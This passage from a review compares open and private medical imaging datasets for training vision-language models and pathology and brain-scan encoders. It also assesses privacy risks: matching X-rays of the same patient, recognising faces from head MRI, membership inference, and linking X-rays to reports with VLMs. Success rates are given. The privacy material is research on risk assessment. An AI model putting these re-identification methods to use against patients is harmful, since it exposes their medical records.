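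In *Hulu-Med*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same kinds of problem when they assembled a training set from public sources. They list text that poorly matches its images, gaps in the types of scan covered, and a few common conditions crowding out many rare ones.

### Consent

The Boston hospital's ethics board waived informed consent for MIMIC-CXR, so nobody asked the patients individually. Such waivers are common when researchers reuse old records and cannot realistically contact everyone. Later users of the data may face no further review, which leaves the original release as the only point at which anyone weighs the patients' interests. *Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design*, for example, did not need an ethics board's decision, on the grounds that ReXGradient is public and de-identified.

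Consent is less clear for the datasets drawn from the literature. A patient who agreed to appear in a case report in 2010 agreed to publication in a journal, and probably never considered AI training. The people who made the teaching videos in Quilt-1M did not make them for AI training either. Consent is clearer for TCGA and GTEx because both programmes collected tissue for research, generally with consent from the patient or, for GTEx, authorization from the donor's family.

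### Releases that change

Public datasets change, which can break a reproduction. The second version of MIMIC-CXR has the same images as the first but new study numbers, so a list of training studies from the old version will not match the new one without a conversion table. Stanford's original CheXpert had 224,316 images from 65,240 patients, and CheXpert Plus has about a thousand fewer images and 515 fewer patients. *RadGenome-Chest CT* (2024) lists 25,692 scans in CT-RATE, while *CT-GRAPH* (2025) lists 25,701. The differences are small, but readers can't tell which version a paper used if it gives no version number.

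PhysioNet handles changes to datasets better than most repositories. Researchers cannot edit a dataset after publication and have to post a new version instead. PhysioNet can still block downloads of an earlier version if necessary. That is sensible if someone finds a patient's name in the files, but it can permanently cut off access to the data used in a study.

Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2025), in *In the Picture*, point out that researchers often discover a dataset's biases and shortcuts after its release, and that nobody keeps track of them. They propose a "living review" that links each dataset to later findings about it. For example, every new user of ChestX-ray14 should be able to learn about its chest drains from such a review.

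### A checklist for usability

A panel of 33 international experts tried to define what makes a public imaging dataset usable for AI, and published the result in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2026 as the TRAM-AI checklist. The panel started with 16 items and kept the 14 that at least 75% of its members rated as both important and feasible. According to Yesil (2026), in *New Checklist Finds Public Imaging Datasets Often Unusable*, the researchers then tried it on ten public datasets:

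- 90% compliance on using a trusted repository, on de-identification and on linking each image to a patient
- 30% on supplying a standard key that assigns cases to training and test sets
- 10% on automatic checks that the downloaded files are complete

If nine of the ten datasets link images to patients, users can split those nine themselves and keep each patient on one side of the split. Yesil's conclusion that low technical compliance leaves the data unusable is therefore too strong. The main problem is that every team makes a different split, so their scores aren't comparable. A damaged download is a smaller problem because a careful programmer can catch it. With only ten datasets, the true rate for standard splits could plausibly be anywhere from under 10% to about 65%, assuming the ten were typical.

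*VIDS* (2026) gives harsher scores, rating four widely used public datasets on 22 points. CheXpert earned 4.5, with none of the five points for provenance or the two for quality control. The brain tumour dataset BraTS did best, with 8.5. But the 22 points come from a file standard that the paper's own researchers designed, so datasets released years earlier were bound to score badly. CheXpert's zero for provenance is more serious because it reflects missing documentation, not just an unfamiliar folder layout.

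### Text written by language models

Reports and captions don't look like the questions a doctor would type into a chatbot, so developers use language models to turn them into conversations. Jiang and colleagues built five such pipelines for Hulu-Med, a family of medical VLMs trained only on public and synthetic data. One expands brief captions into detailed descriptions. The others generate questions and answers, long captions written from scratch, reasoning in several languages, and notes on surgical videos. The full training set has 16.7 million samples, of which 9 million combine medical images or videos with text.

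A model that expands a short caption into a long one has to add detail that the short caption does not contain. That detail is the model's interpretation of the image, including any mistakes, or a guess if the model cannot see the image.

Deperrois and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, the report, labels and other details of an X-ray, but not the image, and asked it to write a conversation in which the assistant answers as if it could see the image. This produced about 86,000 conversations. If the imagined user asks about a rib fracture and the report does not mention the ribs, GPT-4o has to avoid the question or guess, and the natural guess is "no fracture". A VLM trained on enough of these guesses learns to answer without using the image, and several models behaved this way in tests by Lotfinia and colleagues. Deperrois and colleagues acknowledge that the text may contain errors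 and that no expert has checked it, because there is too much of it.

They also had GPT-4o delete every mention of earlier X-rays from the reports. This makes sense for a model that is given one image at a time, because a single X-ray cannot show that an effusion has grown. But MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus both keep each patient's studies in order, and Liu and colleagues found that UniRG-CXR wrote better reports when it could use earlier studies.

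Deperrois and colleagues' release on PhysioNet shows how a source dataset's access terms can restrict datasets built from it. Their full training set had 1,115,021 examples, but they released only 719,675, leaving out those based on CheXpert and PadChest because of those datasets' terms. They describe the missing examples as "not numerous", but these make up 35% of the total. Users who want them have to apply to each source and rerun the pipeline, including the GPT-4o steps.

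That rerun will not give the same text, because OpenAI controls which versions of GPT-4o are available and the model can word its answer differently each time. The saved conversations are therefore the only copy, and nobody can change the prompt slightly to see how much the result depended on it. The same applies to a set of MIMIC-CXR labels on PhysioNet that researchers refined with Google's closed Med-PaLM 2. Outsiders can download the labels and have radiologists check them, but they cannot repeat the refinement. An open-weight model running locally would avoid this problem. It would also keep the records off other companies' servers, as PhysioNet recommends, though it might write worse text.

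## Do models trained on open data perform as well as those trained on private data?

In pathology, image encoders trained on open slides perform nearly as well as the best ones trained on private slides. In chest X-ray reporting, the VLM that led the main public ranking in February 2026 was trained on data that any credentialed researcher can get. For brain scans, however, the strongest models come from hospitals that trained on their own archives, and the open collections are far smaller.

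*Vision Foundation Models in Radiology* (2026), a review of image encoders, found that more than half of the studies it covered relied only on public datasets. But few comparisons change only the training data, so a ranking of models is weak evidence about how that data affects performance.

### Twelve thousand slides against three million

A pathology VLM processes tissue images with an encoder, which developers usually train on slides without text. Encoders therefore allow a cleaner comparison of open and private data than complete VLMs, which can also differ in their reports and language models. For several years developers competed mainly on the number of training slides. Virchow2 was trained on 3.1 million slides, H-Optimus-0 on more than 500,000 and Prov-GigaPath on 171,000, all of them private.

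In *Training state-of-the-art pathology foundation models with orders of magnitude less data* (2025), Karasikov, van Doorn and colleagues at the Zurich company Kaiko.AI and the Netherlands Cancer Institute asked whether that much data is necessary. They trained an encoder called Midnight on about 12,000 public slides from TCGA, using DINOv2, Meta's method for learning from unlabelled images. In DINOv2, a "student" copy of the encoder receives small or partly hidden crops of a patch and learns to match the output of a "teacher" copy, which receives larger crops. The teacher is a running average of the student. Midnight started from Meta's DINOv2 encoder, which had been trained on everyday photographs.

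The team then froze the encoder and tested its output on 12 tasks, such as finding breast cancer cells in lymph nodes, and on predicting gene activity from tissue images. Midnight averaged 0.763 over the 13 scores, and Virchow2, trained on 258 times as many slides, averaged 0.766. The gap is smaller than the margin given for each average (±0.004 to ±0.006). UNI-2, trained on 350,000 slides, scored higher than both at 0.776. The photograph encoder without pathology training scored 0.674.

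Kaiko also had 80,000 private slides from 10,141 patients of the Netherlands Cancer Institute. Adding them raised Midnight's average from 0.763 to 0.767. All of the gain came from one test, in which the classifier had only 20 labelled patches to learn from and its accuracy rose from 0.803 to 0.882. The other 12 scores fell by 0.002 on average. The private slides may help most when labels are scarce, as they are for rare cancers, but the evidence is a single test on a common cancer. A further round of training on larger images raised the average to 0.778, just above UNI-2. Kaiko's best model depends on private slides, but most of its lead over the model trained only on open data came from the larger images.

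The team's ablations (experiments that remove or change one ingredient at a time) used a smaller encoder with 86 million parameters. The team reported the gene test separately, so the averages below cover only the other tasks. The standard DINOv2 recipe did not converge at all on TCGA. With a filter that throws out uninformative patches, such as those showing mostly fat, the encoder scored 0.704. The full recipe, which also keeps the encoder's outputs from bunching together and varies the colour of the stains, scored 0.753. The team then held this recipe fixed and changed the slides:

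| Training slides | Average score |
|---|---|
| TCGA | 0.753 |
| TCGA and the private Dutch slides | 0.759 |
| TCGA and GTEx (public) | 0.750 |
| TCGA and CPTAC (public tumour slides) | 0.744 |
| All four | 0.768 |
| All except the private slides | 0.742 |
| All except TCGA | 0.742 |

Adding the private slides to TCGA alone raised the score by 0.006, and adding them to all three public sets raised it by 0.026. Improving the recipe raised it by 0.049. Adding the extra public slides to TCGA alone lowered the score slightly, but adding them to TCGA plus the private slides raised it by 0.009. Each row is one training run, so the smaller differences could be chance. This is still the most direct evidence available, because only the data changed.

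The full-size encoder did far worse when Karasikov and colleagues trained it on only a tenth of TCGA, about 1,000 slides. They also warn against concluding that small datasets are always enough. They think today's algorithms still have significant unrealized potential that much larger collections could bring out.

### Repeating Midnight with public code

Kaiko released Midnight's weights but not its training code. In *OpenMidnight*, Grandhi, Chihoub and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the training from the published description using the same public slides, and released the code, preprocessing pipeline and weights. They call this a replication, but in this report's terms it is closer to a reproduction with rewritten code. They also changed the training recipe.

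The main change was cost. Midnight trained on 32 Nvidia H100 processors for 14 days. OpenMidnight 1.1, the current version, trained on eight for about 40 hours, at an estimated cost of $800. The first version of OpenMidnight, which the team described in a 2025 blog post, cost about twice as much. Most of the saving came from a shorter training run, which processed about 53 million patches, compared with 384 million for Midnight.

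Grandhi and colleagues tested 14 encoders on THUNDER, a benchmark with 16 classification datasets and four in which the model outlines structures in the tissue. OpenMidnight 1.1 ranked fourth overall and first on outlining. The table combines some of their results with Karasikov and colleagues' averages. "All labels" is the F1 score of a simple classifier trained on the encoder's output with every labelled example, and "16 labels" is the F1 score of one trained on 16 examples per class.

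| Encoder | Slides | Source | Karasikov average | THUNDER, all labels | THUNDER, 16 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI-2 | 350,000 | Private | 0.776 | 85.7 | 79.8 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 177,000 | TCGA, GTEx, HistAI, REG | not tested | 85.4 | 79.4 |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 12,000 | TCGA | not tested | 85.2 | 74.0 |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | Private | 0.766 | 84.7 | 74.0 |
| Midnight | 12,000 | TCGA | 0.763 | 84.7 | 71.5 |
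| H-Optimus-0 | over 500,000 | Private | 0.755 | 83.8 | 76.2 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,000 | Private | 0.752 | 83.6 | 75.9 |

UNI-2 came first overall. GenBio-PathFM, which has no private source listed in its training data, came second and nearly matched UNI-2 even on tasks with few labels. OpenMidnight, trained on 12,000 slides, did not come as close on those tasks. This suggests that 12,000 slides are enough for well-labelled tasks, but that a larger collection, open or private, helps when labelled examples are scarce.

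Prov-GigaPath, whose 2024 *Nature* paper has "real-world data" in its title, is often used to argue for hospital data. In both sets of tests, it scored below the encoders trained on 12,000 public slides, except when labels were scarce. However, its developers also built it to represent whole slides, and the averages from these single-patch tests don't measure that ability well.

OpenMidnight's ranking depends on one THUNDER dataset, the breast tumour set BreakHis, on which it scored 87.4, compared with 72.5 for Virchow2 and 56.7 for Midnight. Without BreakHis, its "all labels" average falls to 85.1, behind Virchow2 at 85.5 and Midnight at 86.6. OpenMidnight also had the worst calibration of the 14 encoders, meaning that the confidence of its classifiers matched their accuracy least well.

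Models trained on TCGA may have an advantage on tests made from TCGA, but this does not explain OpenMidnight's overall result. Three of the 16 classification datasets are made from TCGA, and on one of them Midnight and the two versions of OpenMidnight took the top three places. Without those three datasets, OpenMidnight 1.1 is still about half a point behind UNI-2, and it is a full point ahead of Virchow2.

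Because the code is public, anyone can also see a mistake in the first version of OpenMidnight. The term meant to keep the encoder's outputs spread out had a sign error, so it pushed them together. When the team corrected it, the average on the tests Karasikov and colleagues had used barely changed, from 0.7704 to 0.7689. But on THUNDER with 16 labels, the first version scored 43.6 and version 1.1 scored 74.0. Version 1.1 includes other changes too, so the error may not explain the whole difference.

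### How much data, and of what kind?

Grandhi and colleagues ran their own ablations, using the code from before the correction and one run per condition.

- With a random quarter of the slides, about 3,000, the average score fell only from 0.815 to 0.807. Karasikov and colleagues' failure with 1,000 slides suggests that the minimum lies somewhere below that, if the two recipes are comparable.
- Starting from random weights instead of Meta's encoder lowered the final score from 0.80 to 0.78. Meta has not released the photographs behind DINOv2, so this is roughly the price of a pathology encoder with no closed data anywhere in its history.
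- The largest encoder scored 0.816 and the second largest 0.778, which was below a smaller one at 0.789. That spread is wider than the gap between the best and worst private encoders in the table, so differences in size and tuning can easily hide an effect of the data.
- Removing breast tissue, about a tenth of the slides, lowered scores on breast tasks from 0.845 to 0.824 and on other tasks from 0.784 to 0.780. About three quarters of the loss on breast tasks was on BreakHis, and most of the rest was on BACH, another set of breast tissue images.

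TCGA contains tumours, and the standard tests mostly cover breast, bowel and prostate cancer, which are well represented in it. Hospital archives also include inflamed skin, rejected transplants and tumours too rare for TCGA. If training on private slides gives models an advantage on those cases, these benchmarks would not detect it.

Some encoders also fall between the two categories. THUNDER lists TCGA as the training data for a small encoder called H0-mini, but H0-mini was trained to imitate H-Optimus-0, which was trained on private slides.

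### Chest X-rays

Two VLMs can also differ in their language models and in the reports they were trained on. Jiang and colleagues trained their smallest and largest Hulu-Med models on the same 16.7 million public and synthetic samples. Hulu-Med was the best open model on 27 of the 30 public benchmarks they tested. In report generation on MIMIC-CXR, the version with 7 billion parameters had a RaTEScore of 57.0, compared with 51.3 for MedGemma.

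This comparison doesn't test open data against private data, because Google used no private chest X-rays for MedGemma. The gap must come from something else, such as the training method, the base models, the synthetic text or other public X-rays. Jiang and colleagues call the gap clinically meaningful because radiologists had judged that 81% of MedGemma's reports would lead to the same decisions as the original reports or better ones. But a higher RaTEScore does not guarantee a higher share for Hulu-Med, because the score agrees only moderately well with radiologists' judgments.

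Hulu-Med's lead over other open models also depends on how closely the benchmark resembles public training data. On PMC-VQA, which asks about figures from journal articles, its largest version scored 69.4 and the next-best medical model, Lingshu, scored 57.9. On SurgeryVideoQA, which uses teaching videos unlike Hulu-Med's training footage, its lead over other open models was only 30.1 to 29.9, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 44.8. However, Hulu-Med beat the proprietary models on MedFrameQA, which is also outside its training data.

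Jiang and colleagues describe their Hulu-Med pipeline as "fully transparent, reproducible and cost-effective". The smallest version took about 4,100 processor-hours and the largest 38,000, which supports the claim about cost. They have released the training code, the data pipelines and the weights, which is more than most developers do. But Hulu-Med's image encoder started from Google's SigLIP, and its language models started from Alibaba's Qwen. Google has not released the image-text pairs used to train SigLIP, and Alibaba has not released Qwen's training data. As with MedGPT-oss, an outsider can repeat only the medical training and cannot rule out that a base model was trained on the benchmark questions. Hulu-Med would fail the first of the four criteria that Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues applied to medical language models, which is a fully open base model.

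UniRG-CXR, the chest X-ray model from Liu and colleagues, uses the same kind of closed base model but was better tested. Its medical training data came from four collections available to outsiders. On ReXrank, the public ranking for chest X-ray reports, it beat the previous best model by more than 50% on the ReXGradient and IU X-ray tests. Its training data also included both sources, so some of the margin may reflect familiarity with their style. It also led on private studies from outside its training sources, which is better evidence of its performance.

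Four radiologists ranked the models in the same order, but by smaller margins. They rated reports on CheXpert Plus studies from 1 to 5, and UniRG-CXR averaged 3.92, GPT-5 3.77 and MedGemma 3.41. UniRG-CXR made 2.49 errors per report, against 2.58 for GPT-5. The clearest difference was in clinically significant false findings, with 0.29 per report compared with 0.49. UniRG-CXR had trained on other CheXpert Plus studies, which may have favored it in this test too.

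These results show that open chest X-rays are enough to train a model that generalizes to new hospitals, but they don't rule out a benefit from adding private X-rays. The natural comparison would be with MedGemma 1.5, which was trained on private X-rays from India. The 2025 MedGemma is not a substitute for it.

### Brain scans and the case for hospital data

Open data is scarcer for some kinds of scan than for others. *Vision Foundation Models for Computed Tomography* (2025) describes CT-FM, an encoder trained without labels on 148,000 public CT scans, and reports that it beat leading models on tasks including head CT triage. Public brain MRI is harder to find, partly because the scans can show a patient's face. Neuro-SimCLR, one of the encoders compared in *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts* (2026), was trained on 44,958 scans pooled from 11 public datasets.

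Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Health system learning enables generalist neuroimaging models*, had more than a hundred times as many. They trained an encoder called NeuroVFM on 5.24 million CT and MRI volumes from two decades of routine care at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. NeuroVFM sees part of a scan and learns to predict an abstract representation of the rest, without using reports. The researchers tested it on all the head and neck scans from a later year, more than 50,000 studies, with 156 diagnoses. Its average AUROC was 0.927 on CT and 0.925 on MRI, ahead of all five rivals:

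| Rival encoder | Trained on | AUROC behind NeuroVFM |
|---|---|---|
| HLIP | The Michigan scans, with reports | 0.010 |
| NeuroMAE | The Michigan scans | 0.016 |
| DINOv3 | Web images | 0.022 |
| BiomedCLIP | Biomedical images with text | 0.029 |
| Prima (MRI only) | The Michigan scans, with reports | 0.039 |

The paper presents this as evidence for "health system learning", which means training on the data a hospital produces in its routine care. The table supports that only weakly. Three of the five comparison models were trained on the same hospital data, and the differences among them are as large as the gap to the public models. Neither public model was designed for brain scans, yet DINOv3, a general-purpose encoder for web images, came within 0.022. The test patients also came from the same health system as the training data, which favours the Michigan models.

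The effect of dataset size is a better argument for hospital data. Going from 5% to 100% of the Michigan scans raised the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10, with no sign of levelling off. Even the 5% run used about 260,000 volumes. *From 100,000+ images to winning the first brain MRI foundation model challenges* (2026) reports that the organisers of FOMO25, a 2025 competition for brain MRI models, prepared 60,529 volumes for contestants, less than a quarter as many. If the trend also holds at smaller sizes, models trained on public brain collections would still improve substantially with more scans. In pathology, by contrast, quadrupling the number of slides raised OpenMidnight's score by only 0.008.

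NeuroVFM also beat GPT-5 when the researchers attached a language model to it and had both systems write findings for 300 scans. NeuroVFM got about 10% of the key findings wrong and GPT-5 about 20%, and three clinicians preferred NeuroVFM's reports by more than two to one. The clinicians did not know which model wrote each report, but all three are among the paper's authors. AZoLifeSciences' *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* reports that in a week-long trial on more than 1,100 new scans, NeuroVFM sorted urgent from non-urgent cases with 92.6% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for GPT-5. NeuroVFM missed critical findings in 21 of the 155 patients who had them.

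The same Michigan laboratory has since produced stronger evidence. In *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM, Neuro-VL, on nearly a million Michigan studies and their reports. They tested it on later Michigan scans and on 24 public datasets from 21 countries, with 31,975 questions about where an abnormality is, what it looks like and what it probably is. Neuro-VL beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by an average of 15.9 percentage points and Google's open-weight Gemma 4 by 16.9. Because the test included so many outside datasets, the advantage of being tested on Michigan scans cannot explain most of Neuro-VL's lead.

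But the hospital data cannot explain the whole difference either. Neuro-VL beat NeuroVFM by 23 points, although both learned from Michigan's archive. It also beat MedGemma 1.5, which Google had trained on a large private MRI collection, by more than it beat Gemma 4. Part of the difference comes from Neuro-VL's practice in answering questions. The Michigan team used GPT-5 models to turn its reports into 740,000 question-and-answer training examples, and also wrote the benchmark. The comparison included no VLM trained specifically on public brain scans, so it does not show how well such a model would do.

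A competing hospital model points towards the method. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging*, trained Neuro-JEPA on 1.55 million MRI scans from New York University's health system (NYU), less than a third of NeuroVFM's total. It beat NeuroVFM at NYU, at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston and on public datasets. They conclude that the training algorithm, and not scale alone, is decisive. Their own margins call for some caution:

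- At NYU's main site, Neuro-JEPA's AUROC was at least 5.3% above that of every rival. At the Boston hospital, which had supplied no training data, it was only 1.6% above the nearest one. Huang and colleagues read this as a limit of training on a single health system.
- They retrained the other encoders in full for each task but not NeuroVFM, which may have put it at a disadvantage.
- Going from 10% to 100% of the NYU scans raised the AUROC by only 1.3%, much less than the gain at Michigan. When they put 25,000 poor-quality scans back into the training data, performance fell, which sits awkwardly with the Michigan team's case for uncurated data.

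Huang and colleagues also compared the foundation models with an ordinary neural network trained from scratch for each task, a baseline that most such papers omit. Across 41 comparisons on public research datasets, Neuro-JEPA was the only foundation model that beat this baseline on average. Training on millions of hospital scans therefore did not guarantee an advantage on tasks such as recognising Alzheimer's disease, where the simple network could compete using a smaller labelled dataset.

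### An experiment that would settle it

The FOMO25 challenge gave every team the same training data and let them choose their methods. The winning team used an older type of network and trained it to fill in hidden parts of each scan. To compare open with private data, a study would need to train models with one method on several datasets, then test them on patients from hospitals that supplied none of the training data.

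OpenMidnight makes this affordable in pathology. Researchers could use its public code to train the same encoder on four sets: 12,000 public slides, 12,000 private ones, 80,000 public and 80,000 private. The Netherlands Cancer Institute has the private slides, and GenBio-PathFM's sources show that enough public ones exist. Each set should cover a similar number of patients. Training three times on each set, to measure the variation between runs, would cost about $9,600 in computing at OpenMidnight's price. The larger sets might need longer training to show their value, which would raise the cost. Pathologists at several other hospitals would then label new slides, including the rare and non-cancerous conditions that TCGA lacks.

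If models trained on the small public and private sets scored the same, and models trained on the two large sets did better, performance would depend on the size of the training set, not on who owns it. It would then make sense to collect more public slides. If private slides gave better results at both sizes, hospital archives would contain something the public collections lack. If that advantage appeared only on rare conditions, slides of those conditions would be the ones to release first.

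For brain scans, the Michigan team could train one version of NeuroVFM on FOMO25's 60,529 volumes and another on the same number of its own, then test both at NYU and Massachusetts General. A third run on all 5.24 million volumes would show how much of the lead comes from having more scans. A comparison of VLMs would also have to vary the reports, because a model trained on a public dataset with short reports could do worse than one trained on a private dataset with detailed reports, even if the images were equally good.

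## How great is the privacy risk of releasing scans, reports or model weights?

For most patients the risk seems small, because all the attacks that researchers have measured require the attacker to already have related data, such as another scan of the same person or the hospital's own reports. But a few patients are far more exposed than most, and removing names protects patients less than the word "de-identified" suggests.

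### What de-identification removes and what it leaves

A scan file contains the picture and a header of text fields such as the patient's name, date of birth and record number. De-identification software deletes or replaces the identifying fields. Some pictures also have a name or date printed into the image, which the software has to find and black out. In reports, it searches the free text for names, dates and phone numbers and replaces them with placeholders or invented substitutes. Some hospitals also shift all of a patient's dates by the same random amount, which hides when a scan took place but keeps the intervals between scans.

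It is easy to miss personal information at this scale. *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature* (Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google and the NIH planned to publish 100,000 chest X-rays in 2017. The plan fell through two days before the release, after the NIH told Google that the images still contained personal information. If the software that cleaned the CheXpert Plus reports had caught 99.9% of their almost one million identifying details, about a thousand would remain.

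Even perfect de-identification software leaves the patient's anatomy and medical history in the data, because researchers want them. A report that mentions a rare operation may identify the patient to a colleague or neighbour even if it contains no name.

### The legal tests

Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a hospital can release de-identified records without asking patients. The US health department's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* describes two ways to de-identify them. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, full dates, record numbers and full-face photographs, and must not know of any way to identify the patient from what is left. It can keep the patient's sex, the year of the scan and any age under 90. Under expert determination, someone with statistical training concludes that the risk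 of identification is very small and documents the reasoning. JD Supra's *OCR Releases De-Identification Guidance* notes that both methods leave some risk even when a hospital follows them properly.

Safe Harbor is hard to apply to scans. Its list of identifiers includes full-face photographs "and any comparable images", and the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* treats as unresolved whether a brain scan counts as a comparable image. In July 2026, a package of changes to the HIPAA Privacy Rule was awaiting White House approval. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) lists likely changes to matters such as care coordination and privacy notices, but none to the de-identification tests.

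The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no such list. It does not cover anonymous data, which nobody could trace to a person by any means reasonably likely to be used. Pseudonymous data, in which a code replaces the name and someone keeps the key, has generally counted as personal data. In September 2025, however, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about a banking authority that such data is not necessarily personal for every recipient. A hospital that keeps the key still holds personal data, but a researcher who receives only the coded scans may not, if they have no realistic way to identify anyone. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar rule to the GDPR.

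The same scan could therefore be anonymous for a university laboratory but personal data for a company with a large archive of named scans. Model weights raise the same issue. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advised in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It said regulators should judge case by case how likely it is that someone could extract that data.

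### Matching two scans of the same person

Packhäuser and colleagues trained a network to judge whether two chest X-rays came from the same patient, using the 112,120 images in ChestX-ray14. On 100,000 test pairs from patients excluded from training, its AUROC was 0.994. It relied mostly on the shape of the lungs and ribs. A version tuned differently still recognised 86% of pairs taken twelve years apart, and new disease in the later image made almost no difference. On Stanford's CheXpert dataset, the best network's AUROC was 0.987.

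The attacker needs an X-ray of a known person, and that person must be in the dataset. Even then, a yes-or-no test for each pair of images is unreliable. The network wrongly matched 1.8% of pairs from different people, so comparing one X-ray with all of ChestX-ray14 would produce about 2,000 false matches and a handful of true ones. Ranking the images by similarity works much better, and the top-ranked image came from the right patient 99.6% of the time. But that figure applies only when the patient has another image in the collection, which a real attacker usually would not know.

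With a match, the attacker could read whatever the dataset attaches to the image, which in CheXpert Plus would be the report and personal details such as insurance type. An attacker who starts with an unnamed X-ray and wants a name would need a near-complete register of named X-rays. The *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (2023) calls the matching result unremarkable and argues that the real risk depends on whether an intruder could have such a register. Hospital networks and large insurers might have something close to one, but an ordinary criminal would not.

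### Recognising a face from a head scan

Software can reconstruct a face from a brain scan and compare it with photographs. In earlier tests, Microsoft's commercial face recognition service matched up to 98% of MRI scans to the right person, and *Facial feature removal in magnetic resonance imaging scans* reports up to 78–83% for CT and 42% for PET. Microsoft has since restricted the service. In *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re-identification of Imaging Research Participants*, Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues (2025) tested free software. They photographed 182 volunteers with an iPad, rendered each volunteer's MRI under 81 combinations of camera and lighting, and matched 58–59% of the volunteers correctly, compared with about 1 in 182 expected by chance.

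Here the attacker needs photographs of the people to look for, which are much easier to get than their X-rays. But the set included all the volunteers, and there were only 182. Finding one known person among a few hundred scans is far easier than searching the whole population for the owner of an unknown scan.

Hospitals can remove or replace the face in a scan before releasing it. *Implementation and Validation of Face De-Identification (de-facing) in ADNI-4* reports that the organisers of ADNI, a long-running US study of Alzheimer's disease, tested four programs for doing this on 183 scans. They chose mri_reface, which substitutes an average face, mainly because it never altered the brain. De-facing reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. *Restricted access data in the neurosciences* cites an experiment that identified about 30% of people from de-faced scans, but finds no evidence that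 anyone could pick a person out of a large population this way. The folds of the brain may also be distinctive, but *Modified MRI Anonymization (De-Facing) for Improved MEG Coregistration* points out that using them to identify someone would require another brain scan of the same person.

### Was this patient in the training set?

Releasing only the weights avoids sharing scans, but models tend to be slightly more confident about examples they were trained on. In a membership inference attack, the attacker feeds a person's record to the model and uses its confidence to guess whether the record was in the training set. The Google researchers who withheld the breast screening model in 2020 pointed to this kind of leak.

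Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured the risk for each patient separately. On each of seven medical datasets, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, so that every record was in the training set of some models and not of others. For each record, they compared the two groups of confidence scores and computed

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2+\sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right)$$

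Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, "in" and "out" mark whether the model trained on the record, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If training on a record raises its average score from 1 to 3, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1, the attack's AUROC for that record is 0.92. If the average rises only to 1.1, the AUROC is 0.53, barely better than guessing. A patient's risk is the highest risk among their records.

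Averaged over all patients, the attacks did little better than chance, but for a small group they succeeded almost every time. The size of this group depended heavily on the model. On a set of 16,523 skin photographs, no image reached an attack AUROC of 0.95 with a small network, but one in ten did with a large network pretrained on everyday photographs. The attacks were less successful on the much larger CheXpert set, although larger models were again more vulnerable.

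Unusual records were the most vulnerable to attack. In a mammography dataset, images with findings suspicious for cancer were about 13 times as common among the most vulnerable 1% as in the whole dataset. In emergency records from the Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC-CXR, patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most vulnerable records as overall. A hospital that reports only an average attack rate would hide these differences.

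Knolle and colleagues also attacked two public chest X-ray models, using a third public model for comparison, and reached AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.65. These scores are modest and may partly reflect differences between hospitals, because the members and non-members came from different ones.

To run the attack, someone must have the patient's record, or a good part of it, and be able to query the model. The attack shows whether the patient was in the training set. This reveals a diagnosis if the model was trained only on cancer patients, but almost nothing if it was trained on everyone who had a chest X-ray in Boston. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) had already identified this problem. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) argues that membership alone need not be a harm, but would matter much more if an attacker needed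 only a little information to detect it. Knolle and colleagues found that a few patients in the emergency records remained exposed when the attacker knew only basic facts such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs.

These were classifiers, and models that write reports could leak more. Researchers have extracted whole training passages from general language models, and Knolle and colleagues leave open whether the uneven risk extends to such attacks.

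### Using a VLM to find an X-ray's report

A clinical VLM creates a privacy risk that an image classifier does not, because contrastive training teaches it to match X-rays with their reports. If a hospital releases X-rays but keeps the reports separate, anyone who gets the reports can use a public VLM to look for each X-ray's report.

Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal linkage risk in clinical vision-language models*, tested whether models could match chest X-rays to their reports. They used MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus, which already publish the true pairs, so they could score the matches without exposing anyone. Given an X-ray and 100 reports from MIMIC-CXR, Microsoft's chest X-ray model BioViL-T picked the right report 15.4% of the time, compared with 1.2% for OpenAI's general-purpose CLIP and 1% for guessing. With 10,000 reports, BioViL-T was right for about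 one X-ray in 200 (0.496%), which is 50 times better than chance. When the other reports described patients with the same findings wherever possible, it was still right 0.343% of the time, so it was matching more than the diagnosis.

On CheXpert Plus, the rate with 10,000 reports was 0.153%. This is probably the better guide to the rate at a new hospital, because BioViL-T was trained on MIMIC-CXR, possibly including some of that dataset's test patients.

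A revised version of the study gives the attacker two realistic advantages. The attacker acts only on the matches where the best report beats the second best by the widest margin, and knows some facts about each patient that rule out most of the reports. The table shows how often the 1,000 most confident matches were right on ReXGradient with Google's MedSigLIP, the strongest of eight models.

| What the attacker knows about the X-ray | Typical number of reports left | Correct matches |
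|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24,587 | 0.9% |
| Sex | 12,274 | 2.4% |
| Five-year age band | 1,423 | 11.1% |
| Sex, age band and direction of the X-ray | 327 | 28.7% |
| All of these and the year | 24 | 83.6% |

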